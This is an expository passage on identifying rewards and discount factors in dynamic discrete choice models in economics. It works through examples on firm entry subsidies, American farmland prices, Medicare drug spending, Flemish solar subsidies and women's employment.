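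### Changes that usually are not

When rewards change by a percentage, predicted behaviour is identified if the change multiplies every reward in the model by the same number. It is not identified if the percentage differs between two actions in the same state, as it does with an entry subsidy. If the percentage differs only between states, identification requires special transition probabilities that real applications are unlikely to have. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only three kinds of linear change to rewards keep predicted behaviour identified whatever the transition probabilities are: adding known amounts, multiplying every reward by the same number, and adding the same amount, known or not, to every reward, which doesn't change behaviour.

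The normalization can change the prediction even when agents ignore the future. With β = 0, every A_a is the identity matrix and more policies pass the test, including changes to transition probabilities. But a percentage change to only one action's reward still fails, because choices identify only the difference between rewards, and the size of a percentage change depends on the reward's level.

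Economists also exchange preferences between groups, for instance to estimate how much of the difference between two labour markets comes from workers' preferences. Kalouptsidi and colleagues add a second market to their example, with an entry cost of 6, a scrap value of 8 and a fixed cost of 3, and give the original firm the second market's entry cost. This actually saves the firm 3 and raises entry at low demand from 73.0% to 91.4%. An analyst who sets scrap values to zero estimates entry costs of −0.5 in the first market and −1.6 in the second, so the saving appears to be 1.1 and predicted entry is 81.7%. With fixed costs set to zero instead, the estimates are 113.5 and 63. The firm then seems able to pay 63 to enter and receive 120 when it leaves, so the analyst predicts that it will always enter and never stay.

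If both groups face the same transition probabilities, the normalization doesn't change the prediction for exchanging all the rewards. The prediction is then that one group will behave as the other already does.

Predicting how firms respond to a new action is harder. Suppose the government offers to buy any active firm for 12. Selling to the government and closing in the ordinary way both leave the firm outside the market, so the odds between them depend only on their rewards. The true rewards are 12 and 10, so with extreme value shocks the firm would choose the government's offer about seven times as often as ordinary closure. An analyst who believes that ordinary closure earns nothing would expect almost every departing firm to take the offer, and one who believes that it earns 120 would expect none to. If the government instead offered 2 more than the firm's scrap value, the prediction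 would not depend on what the analyst believed that value to be. In general, for the prediction not to depend on the normalization, the new action's reward must be a weighted combination of existing rewards, with weights that sum to one, plus a known amount, and its transition probabilities must be the same combination of the existing ones.

New transition probabilities are a problem because shaping depends on them. Suppose a licensing board starts rejecting half of all entrants after they have paid the entry cost. Trying to enter, and leaving next period if admitted, is now worth −9 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 10 = −4.25. With the scrap value set to zero, it still appears to be worth 0.5, and with the fixed cost set to zero, it appears to be worth −56.5. The three columns agreed before only because each reward for entering had been adjusted for the potential of a state that the firm was certain to reach.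 A reward learned in one environment can fail in another for the same reason. Changing the discount factor causes the same problem.

### Demand shocks and land prices

If the transition probabilities change so that demand is equally likely to be high, medium or low next period, whatever it is now, all three columns give the same prediction. A firm outside the market enters 87.0% of the time at every level of demand.

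This works because neither the true entry costs, scrap values and fixed costs nor the ones the analyst assumes vary with demand. The potentials that separate the three columns therefore depend only on whether the firm was active, so a new pattern of demand does not change them. More generally, Kalouptsidi and colleagues split the reward into a part that depends on the agent's own past choices and a part that depends on outside conditions through a measured quantity, such as variable profit. With enough variation in outside conditions, the data identify how the agent responds to that quantity, though not the other part of the reward. The data then also identify the effects of policies that change only the measured part or only how outside conditions evolve.

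This exception requires the split to be correct, and Aguirregabiria and Suzuki give an example in which it is not. A shop or hotel needs land, and the price of land affects its entry cost, its property tax and what it receives when it sells and leaves the market. They compare two regions that are identical except that land is 10% cheaper on average in one, and ask what would happen if land prices in the expensive region began to follow the cheap region's pattern. At any current price, firms would then expect lower prices in future. Firms outside the market would have a reason to wait and owners would have a reason to sell now, so at each price firms would be less likely to enter or stay.

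An analyst who sets the scrap value to zero predicts the opposite. At a land price of 10, the predicted chance of entry rises from 5.3% to 7.3%, and the chance of staying in rises from 95.7% to 96.9%. The true scrap value rises by 0.96 for each unit increase in the price of land. The analyst has ruled this out, so must explain the same choices through fixed costs, and estimates that these rise by 0.17 per unit instead of the true 0.03. The analyst therefore treats cheaper land mainly as a reduction in running costs, which makes being in the market more attractive.

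The land example is invented, but the same question applies to published work. Collard-Wexler set scrap values to zero when studying how swings in demand affect the ready-mix concrete industry. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki point out that this is harmless only if the variables that drive demand do not also affect a plant's scrap value. That condition need not hold in other industries. In shipping, for example, Kalouptsidi found in 2014 that scrap values vary dramatically with market conditions.

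### Why welfare is harder than behaviour

Governments often want to know how much a policy would help or harm firms, as well as how firms would respond. In this model, a firm's gain is the change in its value V. Shaping a reward with Φ adds Φ to V. For the fixed subsidy of 0.9, Φ is the same before and after, so it cancels from the change in V, and all three columns give the right gain.

The potential can also change without affecting behaviour. Suppose the firm receives all of the second market's rewards, and demand follows the same pattern in both markets. The analyst can correctly predict that the firm will behave like firms in the second market. But if the analyst sets fixed costs to zero, an active firm's potential is 110 in the first market and 60 in the second, so the analyst understates its gain by 50. If the analyst instead sets scrap values to zero, the potentials are −10 and −8,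 and the analyst overstates the gain by 2. The analyst could not learn the true gain even by observing both markets forever.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that a welfare change is identified only if behaviour is, and they give an additional condition that, together with that, is sufficient. In terms of potentials, this condition requires each candidate reward to have the same potential before and after the policy. This holds, for example, if behaviour is identified and the policy leaves the rewards and transition probabilities of at least one action unchanged. When a policy changes only rewards, adding known amounts to them meets the condition, but multiplying them all by a common number does not, even though the resulting behaviour is identified.

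Even without any policy, a firm's choices do not reveal how much better off it is in the market than out of it. The estimated difference is 10 too low when the scrap value is set to zero and 110 too high when the fixed cost is set to zero. Sale prices of working firms could help estimate this difference, and researchers have used land prices this way for American farms.

### Reporting a range

An analyst without such prices can report every prediction that is compatible with the data and a few weaker assumptions. In the firm example, if the analyst assumes only that the entry cost, scrap value and fixed cost do not vary with demand and are not negative, Φ must lie between about −9.5 and 110. These assumptions rule out a zero scrap value, because it implies a negative entry cost. The entry cost could be anything from 0 to 113.5, and the 10% subsidy could leave entry at low demand at 73.0%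 or raise it to as much as 99.8%. This range includes the true answer of 80.3% but is too wide to be much use.

Stronger assumptions can narrow the range of possible predictions. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, develop methods for calculating such ranges and apply them to a similar invented firm that receives a 20% entry subsidy. The subsidy in fact lowers the share of time the firm is active by 6.4 percentage points, because it encourages exit as well as entry. They first assume that variable profit is known, that staying out earns nothing, and that entry and fixed costs are not negative. These assumptions imply only that the share falls by between 0 and 12.4 points. They then also assume that profits do not fall when demand rises, and that entry costs at least one period's profit but no more than the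 average firm could earn by staying forever. This narrows the fall to between 3.4 and 12.4 points, which rules out no change.

They also revisit a study of real exporters in which Das, Roberts and Tybout compared three ways to subsidize exports. The original study set fixed costs and scrap values to zero and found that subsidizing export revenue gave the highest return and subsidizing the cost of starting to export the lowest. They confirm that ranking under weaker assumptions, provided that scrap values are the same in every state. If scrap values can vary across states, subsidizing entry costs could be the best of the three.

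## American farmland: testing a normalization with land prices

An analyst can test a normalization against any outside measure of V, the value of being in a state. For farmland, sale prices provide such a measure. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used them to test a restriction that coauthor Paul Scott had imposed in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Estimation of Agricultural Land Use* (2013).

In the model, the owner of a field decides each year whether to plant crops. Not planting can mean resting the field (leaving it fallow), using it for pasture or hay, or not managing it at all. The state x includes the field's slope and soil, market conditions w such as crop prices, and the number of years k since the field last grew crops, which is 0, 1, or 2 and over. Planting resets k to 0. For a given type of field, the reward from action a is

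r_a(k, w) = θ₀(a, k) + θ₁ Z(a, w).

Z is the measured return in dollars per acre, and θ₁ converts dollars into the units of the taste shocks. The term θ₀ covers whatever else depends on the field's history, such as the cost of clearing rough ground or the fertilizer an owner saves after resting the soil.

The data combine detailed annual maps of land use with records of land sales, soil, terrain and farm returns. They cover 515 counties from 2010 to 2013 and 132 counties from 2008 to 2013. About 15% of the land is in crops, and owners seldom change how they use their land. After a crop year, they plant again 85% of the time. After one year without crops, they plant 27% to 43% of the time, depending on the year, and after two or more years only 1.6% of the time.

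### Replacing the restriction with prices

Variation in returns identifies θ₁, but choices can't determine θ₀ unless three of its values are assumed for each type of field, one for each value of k. Scott set θ₀ to zero for not planting, whatever the field's history, which assigns all the costs of switching to planting. Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that the literature offers little guidance on what these values should be.

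Prices can supply the same three numbers. The bus engine section derived r_a = (I − βF_a)V + log p_a, in which V was the only unknown. If the price of a field equals V, then in dollars per acre

reward from a = price now − β × expected price next year after a + 734 × log p_a,

where $734 is the estimated value of one unit of taste shock. The analyst still has to assume a discount factor, here 0.95.

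Few fields sell in any one year, so Kalouptsidi and colleagues fitted a regression to 24,643 sales to predict the price per acre from k, slope, altitude, soil, distance to a city, nearby commercial land values, county and year. They used only enough of this price information to replace the restriction, so both sets of estimates fit the owners' choices equally well, and any difference between them comes from the restriction.

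| Average θ₀, dollars per acre | With the restriction | With land prices |
|---|---|---|
| Plant after a crop year | −722 | −1,229 |
| Plant after one year without crops | −2,584 | −1,119 |
| Plant after two or more years without | −5,071 | −4,530 |
| Don't plant after a crop year | 0 | −2,380 |
| Don't plant after one year without crops | 0 | +470 |
| Don't plant after two or more years without | 0 | −455 |

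Kalouptsidi and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the last three numbers are all zero. They estimate that taking a field out of crops costs about $2,380 an acre, with a 95% confidence interval from $1,900 to $4,050. They find this cost reasonable because an owner who turns cropland into pasture or hay has to prepare the land.

The restriction does harm because the omitted cost varies with k, from a cost of $2,380 after a crop year to a gain of $470 a year later. If the cost had been $2,380 for every k, omitting it would have been harmless, because the restriction would have shifted every reward by the same amount.

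The two columns differ by potential shaping, as they must if they fit the same choices. For a field that has just grown crops, planting this year and next is worth $1,047 more in both columns than resting the field this year and planting next, excluding measured returns. But the value of a rested field relative to one that has just grown crops is about $1,970 an acre higher in the estimates based on land prices than in the restricted estimates.

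The restriction also distorts the cost of planting. Owners plant less often after a year's rest than straight after a crop. A model that assumes leaving crops costs nothing can fit this pattern only by making planting much more expensive after a rest, at $2,584 instead of $722. The estimates that use land prices imply that owners keep planting because stopping is expensive, and that a year's rest makes planting slightly cheaper.

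### What a land price measures

Using prices this way requires an assumption about the land market. Kalouptsidi and colleagues make the simplest one, that there are many identical potential owners. A field is then worth V to both its seller and its buyer. The seller won't accept less than V and the buyer won't pay more, so the price must equal V. If potential owners differ, the price may reflect the plans of the highest bidder, who might use the land differently from the owner whose choices are in the data. The data therefore reject only the combination of the restriction and this assumption.

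Many errors in V would be harmless. If the prospect of new housing adds $3,000 an acre to every field, whatever its history, every estimated reward rises by $150 and nothing else changes. Only errors that vary with k matter. For example, if owners tend to rest fields with better drainage, and the data don't record drainage, the regression would attribute the premium buyers paid for drainage to the year's rest.

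Kalouptsidi and colleagues checked whether the fields that sold were unusual and found that they looked similar to American fields in general on recorded characteristics. Sales also had little connection with changes in land use. Of 11 estimated effects on the chance of planting, 10 were statistically insignificant and all were below one percentage point. These checks address which fields sell but cannot rule out unrecorded differences between rested fields and cropped ones.

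Land prices also do not fix problems in the rest of the model. Both columns show very large costs of returning to crops after two or more years out. Most of these fields have been out of crops for much longer than two years, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues accept that unrecorded differences between fields could explain some of the persistence that the model attributes to switching costs.

### Two predictions from the same choices

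The first prediction is how much cropland would eventually expand if crop returns rose permanently by 10%. The long-run elasticity is 0.57 with either set of estimates, so cropland would grow by between 5% and 6%. The two sets would agree on this whether or not the restriction is true, because a 10% rise in a measured return adds a known number of dollars to the reward from planting and, by the theorem in the previous section, such predictions do not depend on the normalization. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also built the second set of estimates to have the same θ₁ as the first.

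The second prediction is about a policy similar to a tax on fertilizer, which would probably become more expensive if governments charged for greenhouse gas emissions. Resting a field lets soil nutrients recover, so the owner needs less fertilizer the next year. Kalouptsidi and colleagues have no data on fertilizer use, so they measure this benefit as the difference between the cost of planting straight after a crop and the cost after a year's rest. They then raise the first cost by 10% of that difference.

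| | With the restriction | With land prices |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit of a year's rest, dollars per acre | −1,862 | 110 |
| Average tax, at 10% of the benefit | −186 | 11 |
| Long-run change in cropland | +32% | −16% |

When the estimates use land prices, the measure is a tax averaging $11 an acre, and cropland shrinks. Under the restriction, the estimated benefit of resting a field is negative, so a tax set at 10% of that benefit becomes a $186 payment to owners who replant. An analyst with only the restricted estimates would therefore model a subsidy while intending to model a tax.

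The published paper is inconsistent in two places. Its table lists the changes in cropland as 0.32 and −0.16 and labels them percentages, but the text gives the first as 32%. The printed formula also adds 10% of the benefit to the reward from replanting, which with these averages would reverse both directions. Subtracting it matches the paper's description and results.

Even the result based on land prices is fragile. Its direction depends on a gap of $110 between two estimated costs, and the 95% confidence intervals for these costs are about $1,900 and $3,700 wide. Some of the error may be common to both estimates and cancel out, but the paper gives no interval for the change in cropland. A 16% fall in cropland also looks large for an average tax of $11, given that a 10% rise in crop returns, roughly $20 an acre, increases cropland by less than 6%. The benefit of resting varies between types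 of field, so the tax on some of them is probably much larger than the average.

### Reporting bounds without land prices

An analyst without land prices could still avoid the restriction by reporting a range, as in the previous section. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues first set out the general method in a 2020 working paper, *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, and developed it further in their 2026 paper.

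When the prediction is a single number that changes smoothly with the reward, the possible values form an interval without gaps, so the analyst needs to find only its two ends. A computer searches for the largest and smallest predictions that meet three conditions:

1. The original reward reproduces the observed choices.
2. The reward satisfies whatever assumptions the analyst is willing to make.
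3. The predicted choices are optimal after the policy change.

The analyst can change the policy or the assumptions without proving a new theorem. The search is also easier when a policy alters few rewards, because fewer of the missing numbers affect the prediction.

For the fertilizer measure, the only missing number that matters for each type of field is the benefit of a year's rest. If the analyst assumes only that resting a field does not make planting it more expensive, the tax cannot be negative. Taxing replanting makes owners less likely to plant in every state, partly because a field that has just grown crops becomes less valuable. The analyst can therefore rule out an increase in cropland without using land prices. To say how far cropland could fall, the analyst would also need an upper limit on the benefit of rest.

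The restricted estimates violate the same assumption on average, so it would have exposed the problem with the restriction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find something similar for the invented firm in their paper on bounds. If entering costs at least as much as the firm earns in one period after fixed costs, no reward with a scrap value of zero fits the firm's choices.

They also report ranges for the exporters from the previous section, 64 Colombian producers of knitted fabric whom they follow from 1981 to 1991. The table gives the extra export revenue per peso of government spending for three subsidies: 2% of export revenue, 28% of the fixed cost of exporting and 25% of the cost of starting to export. Each column adds assumptions to those of the column to its left.

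| | Costs are not negative | Also limits on profits and entry costs | Also the same scrap value in every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue subsidy | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Fixed cost subsidy | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
| Entry cost subsidy | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single value because it adds a known percentage of a known revenue. The other two have ranges because they depend on unobserved costs. Those ranges overlap in the first two columns but not in the last, which assumes that what a firm gains or loses when it stops exporting does not vary with the exchange rate or demand.

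Sampling error adds uncertainty to these ranges, and with so few firms it can be the larger problem. In the last column, the estimated range for entry cost subsidies is only half a peso wide, but its 90% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 13.6. The interval for the revenue subsidy runs from 13.5 to 18.0, so the two barely overlap.

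## Insurance prices, solar panels and the discount factor

The calculations for bus engines, firms and farmland all used a known discount factor β, but β cannot be recovered from choices alone. According to Magnac and Thesmar, Charles Manski proved in 1993 that for every forward-looking agent, there is a myopic agent with different rewards who makes the same choices, as with the two engine owners in the first section. With β = 0 and the reward of the reference action J set to zero, the myopic agent's reward from action a is the log odds of choosing a over J.

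Most applied studies therefore pick a value of β between 0.9 and 0.99, according to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026). Studies that estimate β often report lower values. Researchers usually estimate it with an exclusion restriction, as in the earlier comparison of two garages that differ only in how fast engines age. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) shows how far such a restriction can narrow down β.

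### Two cases in which only the future changes

Medicare Part D insures older Americans for prescription drugs. Abbring and Daljord describe the data that Finkelstein and colleagues studied in 2015, in which patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their total drug spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510. They paid the full cost from there to $5,726. A $100 prescription cost a patient $25 just below the $2,510 threshold and $100 just above it.

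Suppose one patient has spent $1,000 late in the year and another has spent $2,400. Both pay $25 for a prescription today, but the second has nearly used up the subsidized spending, so buying now makes later purchases more expensive. A myopic patient would keep buying as usual until the price jumped, while one who looks ahead would cut back before then. The exclusion restriction is that filling a given prescription brings the same reward at both spending totals. It would fail if patients who have spent more are sicker and need the drug more, and their greater need could then offset the cutback and hide their foresight.

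De Groote and Verboven (2019), in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, studied a larger decision, whether to install solar panels. Between 2006 and 2012, the government of Flanders, in northern Belgium, encouraged households to install them mainly by promising payments for the electricity the panels would produce. It guaranteed new adopters €450 per megawatt-hour for 20 years in 2006, but only €90 for 10 years by the end of 2012. The government announced the many changes in advance and applied them only to new adopters.

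In the model, each of about 2.7 million households decides every month whether to install panels, in one of five sizes, or wait. The panels' price affects the reward in the month of installation, while the guaranteed payments affect only later months. Comparing how adoption responds to the two shows how much households value later money. β also governs how willing they are to wait for cheaper panels, which is why De Groote and Verboven needed a dynamic model. They assumed that households' forecasting errors were unrelated to anything the households knew when they decided, so they did not have to specify how households forecast prices and subsidies.

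De Groote and Verboven estimate that households discounted future benefits at a real interest rate of 15% a year, or an annual β of 0.87, when the market rate was about 3%. A four-kilowatt solar system in Flanders produces 3.4 megawatt-hours a year, so under the original terms it earned €1,530 annually. Leaving inflation aside, 20 years of these payments are worth about €22,800 today at 3% but €9,600 at 15%. They calculate that paying subsidies upfront would have saved €1.9 billion, or 51% of what the programme spent.

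De Groote and Verboven point out that Flemish households may have doubted that the government would keep paying, so the estimate does not show that they were impatient. A household that discounts at 3% but expects a 10% chance each year that the payments will stop for good values them almost the same as a household that trusts the government and discounts at 15%. Either explanation is a reason to prefer upfront subsidies, which require neither patience nor trust, but a more credible guarantee would have persuaded only the households that doubted the government.

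### An equation with one unknown

Abbring and Daljord turn an exclusion restriction into an equation for β. The Hotz–Miller inversion and the definition of v_a give

log [p_a(x) / p_J(x)] = r_a(x) − r_J(x) + β [F_a(x) − F_J(x)] V,

where F_a(x) is the row of F_a that lists the chances of each next state from x. Set r_J to zero in every state. The formula for V in the bus engine section then becomes V = (I − βF_J)^-1 m, with m = −log p_J.

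The exclusion restriction says that action a brings the same reward in two states, r_a(x₁) = r_a(x₂). Subtracting the equation for x₂ from the one for x₁ removes that reward and leaves

log [p_a(x₁) / p_J(x₁)] − log [p_a(x₂) / p_J(x₂)] = β D (I − βF_J)^-1 m,

where D = F_a(x₁) − F_J(x₁) − F_a(x₂) + F_J(x₂).

The left side is the response in behaviour, meaning how much more strongly the agent favours a over J in x₁ than in x₂. In the Medicare case, a is filling the prescription, J is not filling it, and x₁ is the state close to the price jump. Foresight would therefore make the left side negative.

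Each entry of D measures how much more choosing a instead of J raises the chance of one particular next state when the agent starts in x₁ than when it starts in x₂. If D is zero, choosing a instead of J has the same effect on those chances from either starting state, so comparing the two states can't help us infer the agent's patience.

The last part, (I − βF_J)^-1 m, is the value of each next state. The entry of m for a state is what the agent gains there from choosing freely instead of having to take J, and it is large where the agent seldom picks J. The expression expands to m + βF_J m + β²F_J² m and so on. An agent who always took J would earn zero on average, so the value of a state is the sum of the discounted gains from a free choice now, one period later, two periods later and so on, along the path where the agent always takes J.

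Everything in the equation except β comes from the data. The same method works if the restriction sets the rewards of two different actions equal, or sets the difference between two rewards to a known amount. It also works if r_J is an unknown constant. If r_J varies between states in a way the analyst has not allowed for, the equation is wrong, and the estimated β is generally wrong too.

### Two discount factors for the same choices

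It is tempting to conclude that one equation with one unknown settles the matter. But β appears twice on the right side, once as the weight on the future and once inside the value of the future. Abbring and Daljord's first example has two actions and three states. The agent chooses action a 50% of the time in x₁, 49% in x₂ and 10% in x₃, so the response on the left side is log(0.50/0.50) − log(0.49/0.51) = 0.040. From the transition probabilities,

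D = (−0.65, 0.90, −0.25).

Multiplying D by the values of the three states gives the difference in incentives between x₁ and x₂, which is 0.25 × [V(x₂) − V(x₃)] − 0.65 × [V(x₁) − V(x₂)]. Two discount factors solve the equation.

| | β = 0.34 | β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| V(x₂) − V(x₃) | 0.549 | 0.519 |
| V(x₁) − V(x₂) | 0.028 | 0.135 |
| Difference in incentives | 0.119 | 0.042 |
| β × difference in incentives | 0.040 | 0.040 |

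State x₁ is slightly better than x₂, and an agent who takes J stays in the current state 90% of the time. The advantage of x₁ therefore lasts, and a patient agent gives it more weight, which nearly cancels the other incentive. An impatient agent with a large difference in incentives responds the same way as a patient agent with a small one. The restriction holds for both because action a brings the same reward in x₁ and x₂, which is 0.08 if β is 0.34 and 0.28 if β is 0.95.

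Magnac and Thesmar had proposed a restriction that avoids this problem. It uses the comparison of plans from the bus engine section: taking a now and J next period, or J in both, with optimal choices afterwards. They call the difference in value the current value of a. If the current value is the same in x₁ and x₂, all the terms after m disappear and the equation becomes

0.040 = β D m = 0.129β,

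which has the single solution β = 0.31.

The assumption is hard to justify. An economist can argue that a prescription is as useful at one spending total as at another, but the current value also includes what happens after the second period, which depends on β and on all the other rewards. Abbring and Daljord find it hard to think of natural experiments that would change the agent's prospects without changing the current value. They add that applied papers often make the easier assumption about rewards and cite Magnac and Thesmar's theorem, which does not cover it. One such paper, on where people choose to live, assumed that last year's neighbourhood amenities help residents predict future ones but do not affect their present reward. That assumption can narrow β to a few values but does not guarantee a single one.

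### When only one discount factor fits

Abbring and Daljord prove that the solutions are isolated points if the response or D m is nonzero. Hao and colleagues show that there are always fewer solutions than states, so the two solutions in the three-state example are the most it could have.

In some decision problems, fewer discount factors can solve the equation. Suppose the agent takes either a or J now and then takes J for the next ρ periods. If the probability of each state after that is the same either way, the problem has finite dependence, and at most ρ discount factors solve the equation. When ρ is 1, D F_J is zero, so only β D m remains on the right side. Magnac and Thesmar's restriction and the restriction on rewards then lead to the same equation, and β is unique as long as D m is not zero.

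Renewal problems such as Zurcher's have this property. If he is going to replace an engine next month, replacing it this month as well doesn't change its mileage after that. The property also holds when one action ends the problem, as when a firm closes for good. To estimate Zurcher's discount factor β, an analyst would need two mileages at which running costs are known to be equal but future prospects differ. Abbring and Daljord question whether bus engines meet this requirement.

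The method also works for a firm that can return to the market, if its reward for being inactive is zero whether or not it was active before. But the method fails if entry is also free, because the firm can then ignore the future and choose whatever pays best today, so its choices contain no information about β.

A known final period also helps identify the discount factor, β. In the last period there is no future, so choices depend only on present rewards. If those rewards were the same one period earlier, any change in behaviour between the two periods comes from people weighing future rewards, and its size gives β. Yao and colleagues used this argument in a 2012 study of mobile phone plans.

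A single argument often justifies several restrictions. Abbring and Daljord give an example in which one restriction allows the discount factor β to be 0.17 or 0.90 and another allows 0.07 or 0.90, so together they leave only 0.90. They then add sampling error so small that the choice probabilities stay the same to two decimal places. The solutions become 0.16 and 0.91 for the first restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the second, so no value satisfies both. An estimator that allows for this error gives a set containing every β from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91. Abbring and Daljord recommend reporting such a set when the data do not clearly favour one value.

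All of this assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the taste shocks, which determines both the response on the left side and m on the right. If the shocks in the three-state example were normal with the same variance, the solutions would be 0.36 and 0.93 instead of 0.34 and 0.95. Other distributions can change the solutions more. Norets and Tang showed that even when the reward follows a known formula, a set of β values fits the data instead of a single one if the distribution is allowed to depart from the assumed one. If the analyst assumes only that the shocks are continuous and do not persist except through the recorded state, every β from 0 up to 1 fits the data.

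### Restrictions that data can reject

An exclusion restriction can conflict with the data, unlike the value chosen for the reference action's reward. The restriction adds one equation in one unknown, the discount factor, which must lie between 0 and 1. Sometimes no value in that range solves the equation.

Abbring and Daljord show this by changing one number in the three-state example. If the agent chooses a 48% of the time in x₂ instead of 49%, the response doubles to 0.080. No discount factor can now produce a response above about 0.044, so either the restriction on rewards or some other part of the model is false. Magnac and Thesmar's restriction can still be satisfied, with a discount factor of 0.72. With only two states and two actions, the restriction on rewards makes the two states equivalent, so any difference in behaviour between them rejects it.

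The test works only if the estimation method lets β fall outside the model's permitted range of 0 to 1. Many programs restrict β to that range and would return the best-fitting value within it without a warning. Abbring and Daljord's equation can be solved without that restriction, and an estimate significantly above 1 or below 0 is evidence against the model.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the equation may have a solution in the permitted range even when the restriction is false. If sicker Medicare patients need their drugs more, the estimate of β may be too low. Data on health, such as diagnoses, would then help more than additional purchase records.

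### Other sources of information about patience

The most common alternative is to assume a formula for the reward. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018), in *Joint analysis of the discount factor and payoff parameters*, show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known variables with few enough unknown weights, the data generally determine both β and the weights. Normalizing entry costs or scrap values does not affect the estimate of β. They applied the method to American cement producers, separately for the years before and after the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, and obtained discount factors in the range economists usually assume.

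The weakness of assuming a formula for the reward is that the formula itself may determine the estimate of β. For Rust's buses, assuming a straight-line running cost would help to determine β, but engineers have no particular reason to expect a straight line. Abbring and Daljord suggest estimating β first, from the exclusion restriction alone, and then fitting a formula for the reward, so that an error in the formula cannot distort the estimate of β.

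Schiraldi and Levy (2020), in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, look for information in the order of past choices. Standard methods use the order of state–choice pairs to estimate transition probabilities but ignore it when inferring rewards. Order matters when past choices affect which actions are available later. Two histories can then offer the same rewards today but different options tomorrow, and the analyst can observe the difference in options instead of assuming it.

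Schiraldi and Levy prove that β, and the rewards up to a constant, can be identified without setting the reward of one action in every state if one action is sometimes unavailable, with a probability that depends on the history. Rewards that depend on history can also identify them under some further conditions. In both cases the dependence must reach back at least two periods, which excludes the many models of switching costs that include only the previous choice.

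Hao and colleagues instead use restrictions that economic theory places on rewards, such as that profit does not fall when prices rise. Equalities, such as a cost being proportional to an input's price, can narrow β to one or a few values, while inequalities narrow it to a range. These restrictions sometimes identify β even when the rewards remain unknown. In an invented example similar to the one in the market entry section, a firm's variable profit is known, and its entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value do not vary with the conditions that determine variable profit. This is enough to recover the true β of 0.95, but not to separate the other three amounts.

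Hao and colleagues tested the method on fields in Story County, Iowa, that grew either corn or soybeans every year. Soybeans add nitrogen to the soil, so planting corn two years in a row earns money now but hurts the next crop. The model divides fields into three types by how often corn follows corn. Hao and colleagues assume that the reward from planting corn after corn, relative to soybeans, does not fall when market conditions for corn improve. For the type that repeats corn about 40% of the time, this assumption places the discount factor β between 0.681 and 0.848.

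Both limits come from how the future cost of repeating corn varies with the market. When conditions improve from poor to medium, owners repeat corn more often and the future cost falls. If β were above 0.848, the lower cost would more than explain the increase in repeating, so the present reward would have to fall. When conditions improve from medium to good, owners repeat corn slightly less often and the future cost rises. If β were below 0.681, the rise in cost, once discounted, would be too small to explain the decrease in repeating, so the present reward would also have to fall.

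These farmers would be very impatient, with an annual interest rate of at least 18%, but the evidence is thin. The estimates of how market conditions change are based on only 16 year-to-year transitions, and Hao and colleagues smoothed them. Without the smoothing, the range is 0.459 to 0.629, which does not overlap the first range. Two other ways of grouping the fields give ranges that start at zero, and none of the ranges allows for sampling error. No β satisfies the assumption for the half of the fields that almost never repeat corn, so Hao and colleagues conclude that the assumption fails there.

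### What a wrong discount factor does to the reward

One of Abbring and Daljord's examples is a simplified model of women's employment. In each period, a woman is a novice, a learner or a seasoned worker, and she chooses whether to work. Working moves her up a level with probability 0.75, unless she is seasoned. Not working moves her down a level with probability 0.5, unless she is a novice. The reward for working is −0.5 for novices and learners and 0.5 for seasoned workers. The reward for not working is 0, and the discount factor β is 0.8. With these values, novices work 44% of the time, learners 56% and seasoned workers 71%.

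An analyst who sees these choices, knows the transition probabilities and correctly sets the reward for not working to zero can fit the choices perfectly with any β. The table compares the truth with the results of assuming that women ignore the future (β = 0) and of assuming the conventional β = 0.95. The last row shows the predicted effect of raising the reward for seasoned work by 1.

| | β = 0 | β = 0.8 (true) | β = 0.95 |
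|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from working as a novice | −0.26 | −0.50 | −0.59 |
| Reward from working as a learner | 0.24 | −0.50 | −0.84 |
| Reward from working when seasoned | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Novices who work now | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Novices who work after the rise | 44% | 57% | 68% |

Learners work more than novices because they are closer to the higher reward and have experience to lose. An analyst who assumes β = 0 must conclude that learners enjoy the work. With β = 0.95, the analyst overestimates how much the future motivates learners, and so concludes that they dislike work more than novices do.

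The restriction that novices and learners get the same reward from working would have prevented both mistakes, because only β = 0.8 satisfies it. Women's experience in this model does not have finite dependence, but the right side of the equation rises steadily with β, so it equals the observed response at only one value. The weaker assumption that the reward does not fall with experience would rule out 0.95 but allow any β from 0 to 0.8.

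The rise in the last row adds a known amount to one reward. In the market entry section, predictions about such changes were correct whatever the analyst assumed about the reference action, but that result took β as given. Here the analyst has the reference action's reward right, yet the predictions still depend on the assumed β because novices gain from the rise only later. An analyst who assumes β = 0 predicts no effect on novices, and one who assumes 0.95 predicts an increase of 24 percentage points when the true increase is 14.

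## The same agent in two environments

The previous section solved for β by comparing states in which only the agent's prospects differ. If β is known, similar variation can replace a normalization. The observer needs to see the same agent, with the same rewards, in two environments where its actions have different consequences.

In this example, the owner runs buses with the simplified engine from the bus section on a hilly route. Every engine he keeps there is old next period, and he replaces 20.2% of old engines and 3.3% of new ones. He also runs identical buses on a flat route, where a new engine he keeps stays new half the time. The flat route has the same transition probabilities as the report's first example, so he replaces 38% of old engines and 2.3% of new ones there.

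Any reward that fits the hilly route equals the true one plus shaping with some potential Φ. If it also fits the flat route, it must equal the true one plus shaping with some potential Ψ there, and Ψ may differ from Φ. With β = 0.9, the changes to the four rewards are:

| | Hilly route | Flat route |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a new engine | Φ(new) − 0.9Φ(old) | 0.55Ψ(new) − 0.45Ψ(old) |
| Keep an old engine | 0.1Φ(old) | 0.1Ψ(old) |
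| Replace a new engine | 0.1Φ(new) | 0.1Ψ(new) |
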